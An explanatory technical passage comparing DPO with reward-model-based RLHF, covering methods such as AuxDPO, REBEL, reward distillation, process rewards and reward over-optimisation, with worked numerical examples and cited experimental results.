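The two methods compare more evenly when the reward isn't sparse, meaning that most features matter. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards with d_R features and linear policies with d_P features. Leaving aside the loss from the KL penalty, they found that the shortfall in reward is of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage training and d_P/(βn) for DPO. With the best choice of β, DPO's shortfall becomes √(d_P/n), so the two shortfalls differ only in the number of features. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO's shortfall would be twice that of two-stage training.

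Nika and colleagues argue that two-stage training does better when there are fewer labels than features, as is common with language models. But in that case √(d_R/n) is above 1, and they assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. They also find that if the reward family is too weak, two-stage training keeps an error that more labels cannot remove. DPO can reduce its error by lowering β as the dataset grows, if the policy family is adequate.

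### When the mix of comparisons decides the policy

In Shi and colleagues' example, DPO with a weak policy family ended at the reference policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited labels from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

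Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 it matches the reference policy, which gives each response a probability of one third. A positive θ makes A more likely than C but B less likely than C, and a negative θ does the reverse.

Most of the labels compare A with C, and raters choose A 73% of the time. Pairs that appear more often have more influence on the fit, as in any misspecified Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore raises θ to match the labels on A and C, which makes B, the best response, the least likely. The table gives the results for β = 1, with the remaining comparisons divided equally between the other two pairs.

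| Method | Comparisons between A and C | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 90% | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO | One third | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Two-stage training | Either | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

Two-stage training gives the same policy for both datasets because its reward model can score each response separately, so with unlimited labels it learns the true reward gaps whatever the mix. With an accurate reward, the second stage cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because a policy with a lower reward would also incur a KL penalty, making it worse than the reference policy. This advantage would disappear if the reward model had the same restriction as the policy.

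Two-stage training can still leave a worse response more likely than a better one if the reference policy strongly favoured the worse one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this is easier to deal with than DPO's failure, because the cause is too strong a penalty or an inaccurate reward model, and developers can adjust either. According to the paper, standard monitoring does not detect DPO's failure.

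A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but there are far more possible responses than that. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that real policies cannot express every reward either. Their example doesn't show how far a large model falls short, or how often an unbalanced dataset would reverse a preference in practice.

### Repairing DPO without a reward model

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that many different rewards lead reinforcement learning to the same policy when the policy family is limited. In their example, adding 1 to the rewards of both A and B barely changes the best θ if the KL penalty is strong, because changing θ mainly shifts probability between A and B.

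AuxDPO gives every response in the training data an extra number, which it adds to the response's implicit reward before calculating the loss. It learns these numbers together with the policy, but restricts them to changes that would not affect the policy that reinforcement learning chooses. To a close approximation under a strong penalty, this means that

average of δ(y) × ∇ ln π_ref(y) = 0

where δ(y) is the extra number for response y, the average is over the reference policy's responses, and ∇ ln π_ref(y) describes how small changes to the model's parameters would alter the log probability of y.

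In the example, the restriction forces A and B to have the same extra number. The extra numbers can then account for the gap between C's reward of 1 and the average of 2.5 for A and B, so θ only has to account for B's reward being 1 higher than A's. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives B a probability of 51% and reaches an average reward of 2.20, regardless of the mix of comparisons. This is below the 2.42 from two-stage training, but the two policies get closer as β increases. AuxDPO uses the same labels as DPO and no reward model, so its improvement over DPO comes from how it uses those labels.

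The theory applies less directly to real language models, which usually have far more trainable parameters than training responses. In that case, the extra numbers generally must all be zero to satisfy the restriction exactly, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore enforce the restriction only loosely, on one batch of data at a time, and keep the numbers from all shrinking to zero.

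They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained one group of models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and the other on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to other MMLU-Pro questions. IPO and DPOP are existing variants of DPO. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly.

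| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also ranked pairs of responses more accurately than DPO in all 12 comparisons across three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. If limited policy families cause DPO's problems, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues did report a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer, but AuxDPO was also more accurate when they trained the whole model. Either the full model is still too limited to express the raters' preferences, or the extra numbers help for some other reason, such as absorbing noise in individual labels. The experiments didn't include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it on real text.

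## Training signals that an explicit reward makes possible

AuxDPO learns an extra number for each response in the training data, whereas a reward model can score any response. Developers have found several ways to train on these scores that preference labels alone don't allow. Some of the gains come from putting existing evidence into a more useful form. Others come from new evidence included with the scores, often from another model.

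### Scores for the policy's own responses

The 300 pairs that Swamy and colleagues got from 25 summaries of a post covered new responses, but they needed no new human labels and added no evidence about the raters. Suppose a policy starts ending every summary with the same stock phrase during training. If raters never saw such a summary, direct training has no pair that discourages the habit. A reward model that generalises well can score summaries with and without the phrase, and the policy can learn from the difference.

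In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained some Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts using DPO on human labels, and others using iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy writes two summaries of a post, the one the reward model scores higher counts as preferred, and the process repeats with the updated policy. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The models' win rate was higher with iterative DPO, at 47.2% versus 42.7% for models with 1.4 billion parameters and 63.1% versus 53.7% for models with 2.8 billion. The two methods trained on different sets of posts, which may account for part of the difference.

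The reward model gave the larger models' summaries almost the same average score after DPO (2.40) as after iterative DPO (2.37). But DPO moved the policy more than twice as far from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 64.3 against 28.1. The reward model's scores did not reflect a difference that appeared in GPT-4's evaluation, perhaps because DPO's summaries were less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

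### Using the size of the gap

Iterative DPO uses only the order of the two scores. Suppose the reward model's scores differ by 0.1 in one pair of responses and by 4 in another. Both pairs get the same label. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so its implicit rewards are all zero and it gives each label a probability of 50%. DPO therefore gives both pairs the same weight, 0.5. Yet with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives the two responses in each pair equal probability, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response 1.2 times as often as the other in the first pair and about 3,000 times as often in the second.

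Gao and colleagues' method, REBEL, trains the policy to reproduce the gap itself. In each round, the current policy π_t writes two responses, y and y′, to a prompt, and the next policy π minimises the average of

[ (1/η) (ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_t(y′))) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) ]²

The first part is the difference in implicit reward, with the current policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β. The loss is zero when this difference equals the gap in the reward model's scores. At the start of a round, the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference is 40 times as large for the pair with a gap of 4 as for the pair with a gap of 0.1. Once the difference reaches 0.1 in the pair with the smaller gap, the loss stops increasing it, and if training overshoots, the loss reduces it. At a difference of 0.1, DPO would still increase the difference, with a weight of 0.475.

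Developers could get a similar effect by keeping DPO's loss and replacing each label with the probability that the reward model predicts, 52.5% for the first pair and 98.2% for the second. The initial pushes would then be 0.025 and 0.482. The effect comes from training the policy on the whole score instead of a score rounded to a yes or no.

If REBEL fits every reward gap exactly, the new policy is proportional to π_t × exp(η r̂). As in the earlier example of training in rounds, each round uses the current policy as its reference, so the odds of the better responses keep growing unless something else limits them.

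Perfect fits are unrealistic, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for imperfect ones. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of any rival policy by an amount of order

√(1/T) + √(Cε)

where ε is the average squared error of the fits. C measures how well the sampled responses cover the rival's, and is the largest ratio between the rival's probability for a response and the probability of sampling it. If the rival writes some excellent response 10% of the time and the samples include it once in a million, C is at least 100,000 and the guarantee is nearly worthless. The shortfall is also in terms of whatever reward the developer supplies, so for a learned reward the theorem promises a high score, not high quality.

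On the Reddit summaries, REBEL's win rates were 55.1% and 70.2% for the two model sizes, 7 to 8 points above iterative DPO. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, which also uses the size of the scores, reached 51.7% and 67.4%. In these tests, using the size of the score gaps raised win rates about as much as using new responses did.

A second experiment suggests a smaller benefit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote five responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and the worst. Gao and colleagues then trained separately with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same pairs. The figures are win rates on two chat-quality benchmarks, one of which also has a length-corrected version.

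| Training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5% |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4% |
| REBEL, three rounds | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

Training on scored responses roughly doubled the first two measures. Using the gaps between scores added 3.4 points to one measure and almost nothing to the others. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted in the later rounds. ArmoRM also added information from its own training data, so the large gain over the untrained model doesn't measure what a developer could get from a fixed set of labels.

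### Graded targets from the same labels

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, address that question more directly. They fit a reward model to the preference labels, use it to score the same labelled pairs, and train the policy to match the score gap in each pair with the same squared loss as REBEL. The method uses no responses or labels beyond those in the original dataset. They call this distillation, the usual name for training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

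An explicit reward could help because most pairs have only one label, and a larger gap between the two responses' rewards always fits a single label better. Fisch and colleagues show what this does to DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each response separately. Every optimum gives all the rejected responses a probability of zero, while the chosen ones only need to stay above zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses that appear in no pair, and the penalty β only slows this down.

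They also analyse a simple policy that ignores word order. Suppose the chosen response is "the film is good" and the rejected one is "the film is bad". Training raises the weight of "good", lowers the weight of "bad" and leaves the other weights unchanged. Eventually the most likely four-word output is "good good good good", and the probability of the chosen response falls almost to zero.

A reward model gives every pair a finite gap, so distillation has a definite stopping point. The reward model can still overfit, since it also learned from single labels, but developers can restrain it more easily than the policy, for example by stopping its training early. Its gaps also reflect what similar pairs have in common.

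To test this, Fisch and colleagues relabelled Reddit summaries with a reward model, which they treated as the true reward. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the relabelled data as a whole. Every version of distillation clearly beat DPO when the longer summary won no more than half of the training pairs, and distillation from a single reward model did best when the longer summary won most of them.

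On ordinary helpfulness data with no added bias, the advantage nearly vanished. The policy distilled from one reward model beat the starting policy in 65.6% of comparisons, against 64.2% for the DPO policy. When the two trained policies were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties. Without new labels or responses, a graded target seems to protect against bad data more than it improves results on good data.

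Their most robust version distilled from five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. For each example, the policy learned from whichever reward model best matched its own implicit reward. When the full training set favoured short summaries, this was often a reward model trained on data that favoured long ones. Combining snapshots of one reward model from different points in its training didn't help. The benefit therefore depended on the researchers knowing that length was misleading and choosing the subsets accordingly.

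### Offsets and averages

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep DPO's loss but require the chosen response to lead by a set amount Δ:

loss = −ln σ(implicit reward gap − Δ)

In most of the experiments, Δ is the logarithm of the gap between the two responses' scores. At the start of training, the push on a pair with a gap of g is then g/(1 + g), which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.8 for a gap of 4. The push shrinks as the implicit gap grows but never reaches zero, so this method, unlike regression, has no stopping point.

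In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 2. Two positive reviews, or two negative ones, differ by at most 0.5, so the offset method gives such a pair a weight of no more than a third. A positive and a negative review differ by 1 to 2 and get a weight between a half and two-thirds. DPO gives every pair a half, so the main effect of the offset is to reduce the weight of pairs with similar scores. With 5,000 pairs, all of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence came from the offset method. In a similar experiment on toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset method nearly halved toxicity, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset method's results.

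The offsets in both experiments came from the classifier that also defined success, so they gave the policy information that the labels left out. For summaries, Amini and colleagues took the offsets from human ratings on a seven-point scale, which also add information beyond the labels. The offset method then beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 of 100 comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With so few comparisons, only the result of 62 is distinguishable from chance. Whitfill and Slocum's CDPO is a similar method that regresses on gaps labellers stated in dollars. In all of these methods, training on a gap helps only to the extent that the gap is accurate. Whether a learned gap reflects how strongly people feel is a separate question.

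A more recent method, from *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), makes less use of the exact scores. It modifies GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. The paper shows that with unlimited samples and exact optimisation, each round of the method's standard form removes every response that scores below the current average and keeps the others in their original proportions. If four equally likely responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5, so the first round keeps the last two at 50% each. The average is then 2.5, so the second round keeps only the best one. The size of a score matters only through its effect on the average.

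Haldar and colleagues nevertheless report better results than GRPO on mathematical reasoning. Answers to math problems are usually either right or wrong, so ignoring the size of a score loses little information.

### Credit for parts of a response

A reward model usually gives one score to a complete response, although the policy generates the response one token at a time. If a 100-token summary scores badly because of one wrong name, reinforcement learning needs many other summaries to identify the name as the cause.

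The delay also weakens the signal. PPO trains a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished response. Until those predictions are good, PPO has to pass the score back from the last token, and a common setting shrinks it by 5% at every token. After 100 tokens, only about 0.6% of the score reaches the first one. If developers split the same score equally across the 100 tokens, about 20% of it reaches the first token.

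*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score for a response among its tokens according to attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's final calculation. If a response scores 2 and "Ramaphosa" has half of the attention, that token gets a reward of 1 and the others share the rest. The reward model calculates these weights anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation.

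Dividing the score this way doesn't change which policy is best, because the parts add up to the original score. Every complete response earns the same total as before, and so does every policy on average. Chan and colleagues present this as a case of potential shaping. Their basic formula adds the parts to the original score, which doubles the total. That would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, but they kept the total constant in their experiments.

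The table gives the average reward over training, so a higher figure can mean faster learning, a better final policy, or both.

| Task | One score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with attention shares reached the ordinary method's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. The dialogue results bear more on the question of information, because equal shares add nothing to the total score and the response's length, yet account for 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, training on a single final score often collapsed, while training with equal shares remained stable. They didn't search extensively for settings that might have prevented the collapse.

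Attention shares are flawed because every share has the same sign as the total. If an answer names the wrong president but recommends checking a recent source, and its total score is negative, the good advice gets a negative reward too. The later *RED* (2024) also spreads a reward over tokens, and reports consistent improvements over a single final score in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

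### Step rewards from final answers

Developers often want a score for each step of a mathematical solution. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. Math-Shepherd scores each step automatically by having a model complete the solution several times from that step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A solution with ten steps and eight attempts from each takes 80 completions.

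Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from an implicit reward that they train only on whether final answers are right. The reward for a step is

β ln(π(step | text so far) / π_ref(step | text so far))

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so these rewards add up to the implicit reward of the whole solution. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after any step is the token-level value from the analysis of DPO, which is an average over possible endings that gives more weight to those with higher rewards. It lies between the ordinary average and the best ending's reward. If half of the endings have a reward of 1 and half have 0, the running total is 0.72 with β = 0.5 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, which they used. With a small β, it depends more on whether a good ending is possible than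 on how likely one is.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems. They then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three models, including the original Llama model, and judged each solution by its weakest step. The table averages the results over all nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
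|---|---|
| At random | 39.1% |
| By the Llama model's own probabilities, with no further training | 45.8% |
| By Math-Shepherd's step scores | 47.8% |
| By implicit step scores, trained with DPO on final answers | 50.4% |

A model that had learned nothing from these solutions already achieved more than half of the improvement over random choice. The implicit version that needed the least computation scored 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit reward changed its accuracy from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have made better use of them.

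The same experiment shows that a model can be good at judging solutions but worse at writing them. The Llama model solved 45.2% of the problems before the DPO training that made it the best judge, and 25.8% afterwards. This agrees with the Hamiltonian-cycle result, in which an implicit reward ranked routes almost perfectly but its policy found none.

PRIME, a 2025 method, brings implicit step rewards into reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the policy generates several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. A separate scoring model learns from these checks and supplies a reward for every token. The policy then trains on both the token rewards and the checked outcome. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers other methods that work without being given step labels, such as FreePRM, which labels the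 steps itself according to whether the final answer was correct.

These methods don't guarantee the same best policy as the outcome reward alone. Splitting an implicit reward into steps preserves its total, but PRIME adds that total to a separate reward. For example, if a correct solution gets 1 from the check and 0.2 from the scoring model, while a wrong one gets 0 and 1.5, the wrong solution earns more. Training the scoring model on every new batch should make such cases rarer. Errors can also build up when an algorithm sums the rewards of all later steps, so PURE, another method in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, changes the sum.

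### When the scores barely differ

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone doesn't predict how well a policy will learn from the reward model. The scores the model gives to the policy's own responses also have to differ enough.

Suppose four equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, which ranks all six pairs correctly. Another scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3, which ranks one pair incorrectly. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its score is above the average. If the policy can adjust each response separately, its average true reward at first rises 80 times as fast with the less accurate model.

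Razin, Wang and colleagues measure the spread as the variance in scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. In their analysis, the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Since the variance depends on what the policy writes, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

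Multiplying the closely spaced scores in the example by 100 would spread them out, but it would also enlarge their errors. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation, so it treats 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 exactly like 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model's scores are typically wrong by 0.02, differences of 0.01 are mostly noise, and GRPO turns them into full-sized rewards and penalties.

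Rescaling also fails when all the scores are equal. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a program gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. In about 98% of groups of 16 attempts, every score is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A learned reward that gives partial credit for a sound approach would give these attempts different scores, even if it sometimes ranked two of them wrongly.

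Developers can also widen the spread in scores by choosing which responses to compare. If scores follow a normal curve, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by 2.3, and the best and worst of 25 by 3.9. Gao and colleagues chose the best and worst of five partly for this reason and found that the wider gaps helped. Swamy and colleagues used the best and worst of 25, which also widens the gaps.

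### Where developers still learn the reward

A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run code against tests, and in these areas such checks have taken over much of the role of learned rewards. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. After training it to imitate examples, they used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on maths and executable code, both for the version that answers directly and for the one that reasons first.

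When a program tests 25 solutions, each result is a new fact about that solution. Scoring the same solutions with a learned reward model adds no information about what raters want. The data processing inequality still holds, but testing each new attempt can add evidence. That evidence covers only what the tests measure, which may not include whether the code is easy to read.

Most requests to a language model have no such test, so Sun and van der Schaar consider learned rewards vital for them. Haldar and colleagues similarly use checkable rewards for maths, code and tool use, and preferences for safety and conversation quality. For safety, they combine two losses. One trains on a learned reward's scores for the policy's own responses. The other trains directly on preference pairs, which limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. Their proof that the combination raises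 the average reward assumes that the learned reward never contradicts the preferences.

A third option is a written rubric that lists what a good response should contain. A language model judges each response against the rubric, so the information comes from the rubric's author and the judge's training, and no rater has to compare responses. This suits areas such as fiction, where *Rubric Curriculum RL* found that larger models gained more from judging their own work.

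Even in mathematics, some answers are hard for a program to check, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trained language models to judge them instead. Where programs can check the final answer, PRIME uses the results of those checks to train a reward model for the intermediate steps.

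## When the learned reward is wrong

A reward model extrapolates when it scores a response unlike any that raters have compared. Suppose the labelled answers are 50 to 300 words long and raters usually choose the longer one. A reward model fitted to these labels may learn to raise the score a little for every extra word. It would then give a 3,000-word answer a very high score, although the labels contain no evidence that anyone wants an answer that long.

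Optimisation makes errors in the learned reward matter more, because searching for high scores finds overrated responses as well as good ones. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Best-of-n sampling with noisy scores

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of ten responses has an average score of 2.2, but its average true reward is only 1.1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of the apparent gain that is real:

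Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

Here the share is one half for every n, so errors of this kind waste half of the apparent gain but never make quality fall.

Quality can fall if the reward model's errors are much larger for unusual responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of −2, but the reward model scores it 10.

| Responses (n) | Score, ordinary errors only | True reward, ordinary errors only | Score, with the misjudged kind | True reward, with the misjudged kind |
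|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −0.4 |

A sample of ten rarely contains a misjudged response, but a sample of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and the reward model then picks it. As the sample grows from 100 to 1,000, the average score almost doubles, but the chosen response becomes worse than one picked at random.

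### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a gold reward model, meaning a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels and optimised a policy against each one.

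The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

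They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, because independent noise like that in the first example cannot cause a fall. They found that using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the final gold score, but training a reward model four times on the same comparisons did not.

A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the initial one but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

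In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as Swamy and colleagues did in their first theorem, and trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. With 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the entropy bonus over-optimised and failed to beat the starting model. Training with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate ten times higher. They ran each setting only once, but the result makes sense because an entropy bonus doesn't keep responses close to those the reward model learned from.

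### How far a given number of labels can go

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the models they fitted to its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each fitted model reached. The peak grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in M would raise the peak by only 40%.

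Their theory explains why the growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal curve is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together these give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

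The limit applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, with or without an explicit reward model. But the theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a label gives no information about responses outside the pair. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to such responses, so the main evidence for the formula is its fit to the measurements. For the smallest model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain, though √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger models.

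### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct training has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their GPT-4-judged win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the best results came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

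The smallest models over-optimised soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with response length. But a version of DPO that corrects for length over-optimised too, so length was not the whole problem.

Part of the cause is that the labels don't determine the probabilities of unlabelled responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and two labels comparing A and B, where A is preferred in one label and B in the other. If the reference policy made A and B equally likely, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C, which no rater has seen, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Fisch and colleagues found a similar drift towards unseen responses when every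 pair has one label, but here it can happen even when the labels are balanced.

The labels don't determine an explicit reward model's score for C either. But in two-stage training, developers can see that score before they train on it and lower it if they have reason to distrust it.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose it scores every response correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. If this response makes up one in 10,000 responses in the training data, the average squared error is 0.0001. If every other response scores below 1, a policy trained without a penalty will learn to write this one every time, and the average squared error on the policy's responses will be 1.

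Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove when a small error is enough:

|average score − average true reward| ≤ C × √(average squared error on the training data)

Both averages on the left are over the policy's responses. C measures how far those responses have moved from the training data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability in the training data.

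In the example, C is 100 for the policy that always writes the overrated response, so the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the error. For a policy that writes that response 1% of the time and otherwise follows the training data, C is about 1.4 and the limit is 0.014. A small training error is therefore enough if the prompts are similar to those in the training data and the policy writes no response much more often than it appears there. Developers cannot check the whole condition, because measuring the squared error would require the true reward.

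A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 0.08, but its C is 10 and its average score is higher by 100. Since the other 99% of its responses are unchanged, its true quality has barely improved, if at all.

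*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy's average score under the learned reward can rise without limit while its true quality stays no better than the reference policy's, even as its KL divergence from that policy approaches zero. This can happen when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality, without limit if the true reward is unbounded.

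Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. This is reassuring, but the independence assumption is less well supported. They say it seems to fail in practice, and it also fails in the best-of-n example, where a bad response has the largest error.

More labels may not help if they cover the wrong responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four options. On average, the option with the highest fitted score has a true reward at least 0.1 below that of the best option, however many comparisons there are.

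Suppose A is the best of three responses, A, B and C, and its reward is 1 higher than C's. Raters compare A with B thousands of times but compare A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison and getting the highest fitted score. A policy that always writes the top-scoring response therefore loses 0.27 in reward on average, and more comparisons between A and B would not change this.

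Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism can solve the problem. They consider every reward that fits the comparisons reasonably well and judge a policy by its lowest score under any of these rewards. One comparison leaves a wide range of possible rewards for C, so the pessimistic policy chooses A. They prove that, with d features and n comparisons, the policy's shortfall is at most of order √(d/n) times a factor that is small if the data cover the best policy's responses well. The data need not cover bad responses, because pessimism steers the policy away from responses with little data. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

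### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Nobody can calculate this range of rewards exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it by training several reward models, called an ensemble. The models all fit the labelled pairs but may give different scores to an unfamiliar response. Differing scores are a sign that the labels do not determine the score for that response.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The labels came from a gold reward model, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement among people.

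In best-of-n sampling, the two pessimistic methods showed no over-optimisation even with 12,500 responses. Simple averaging still over-optimised when some labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation on their own, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

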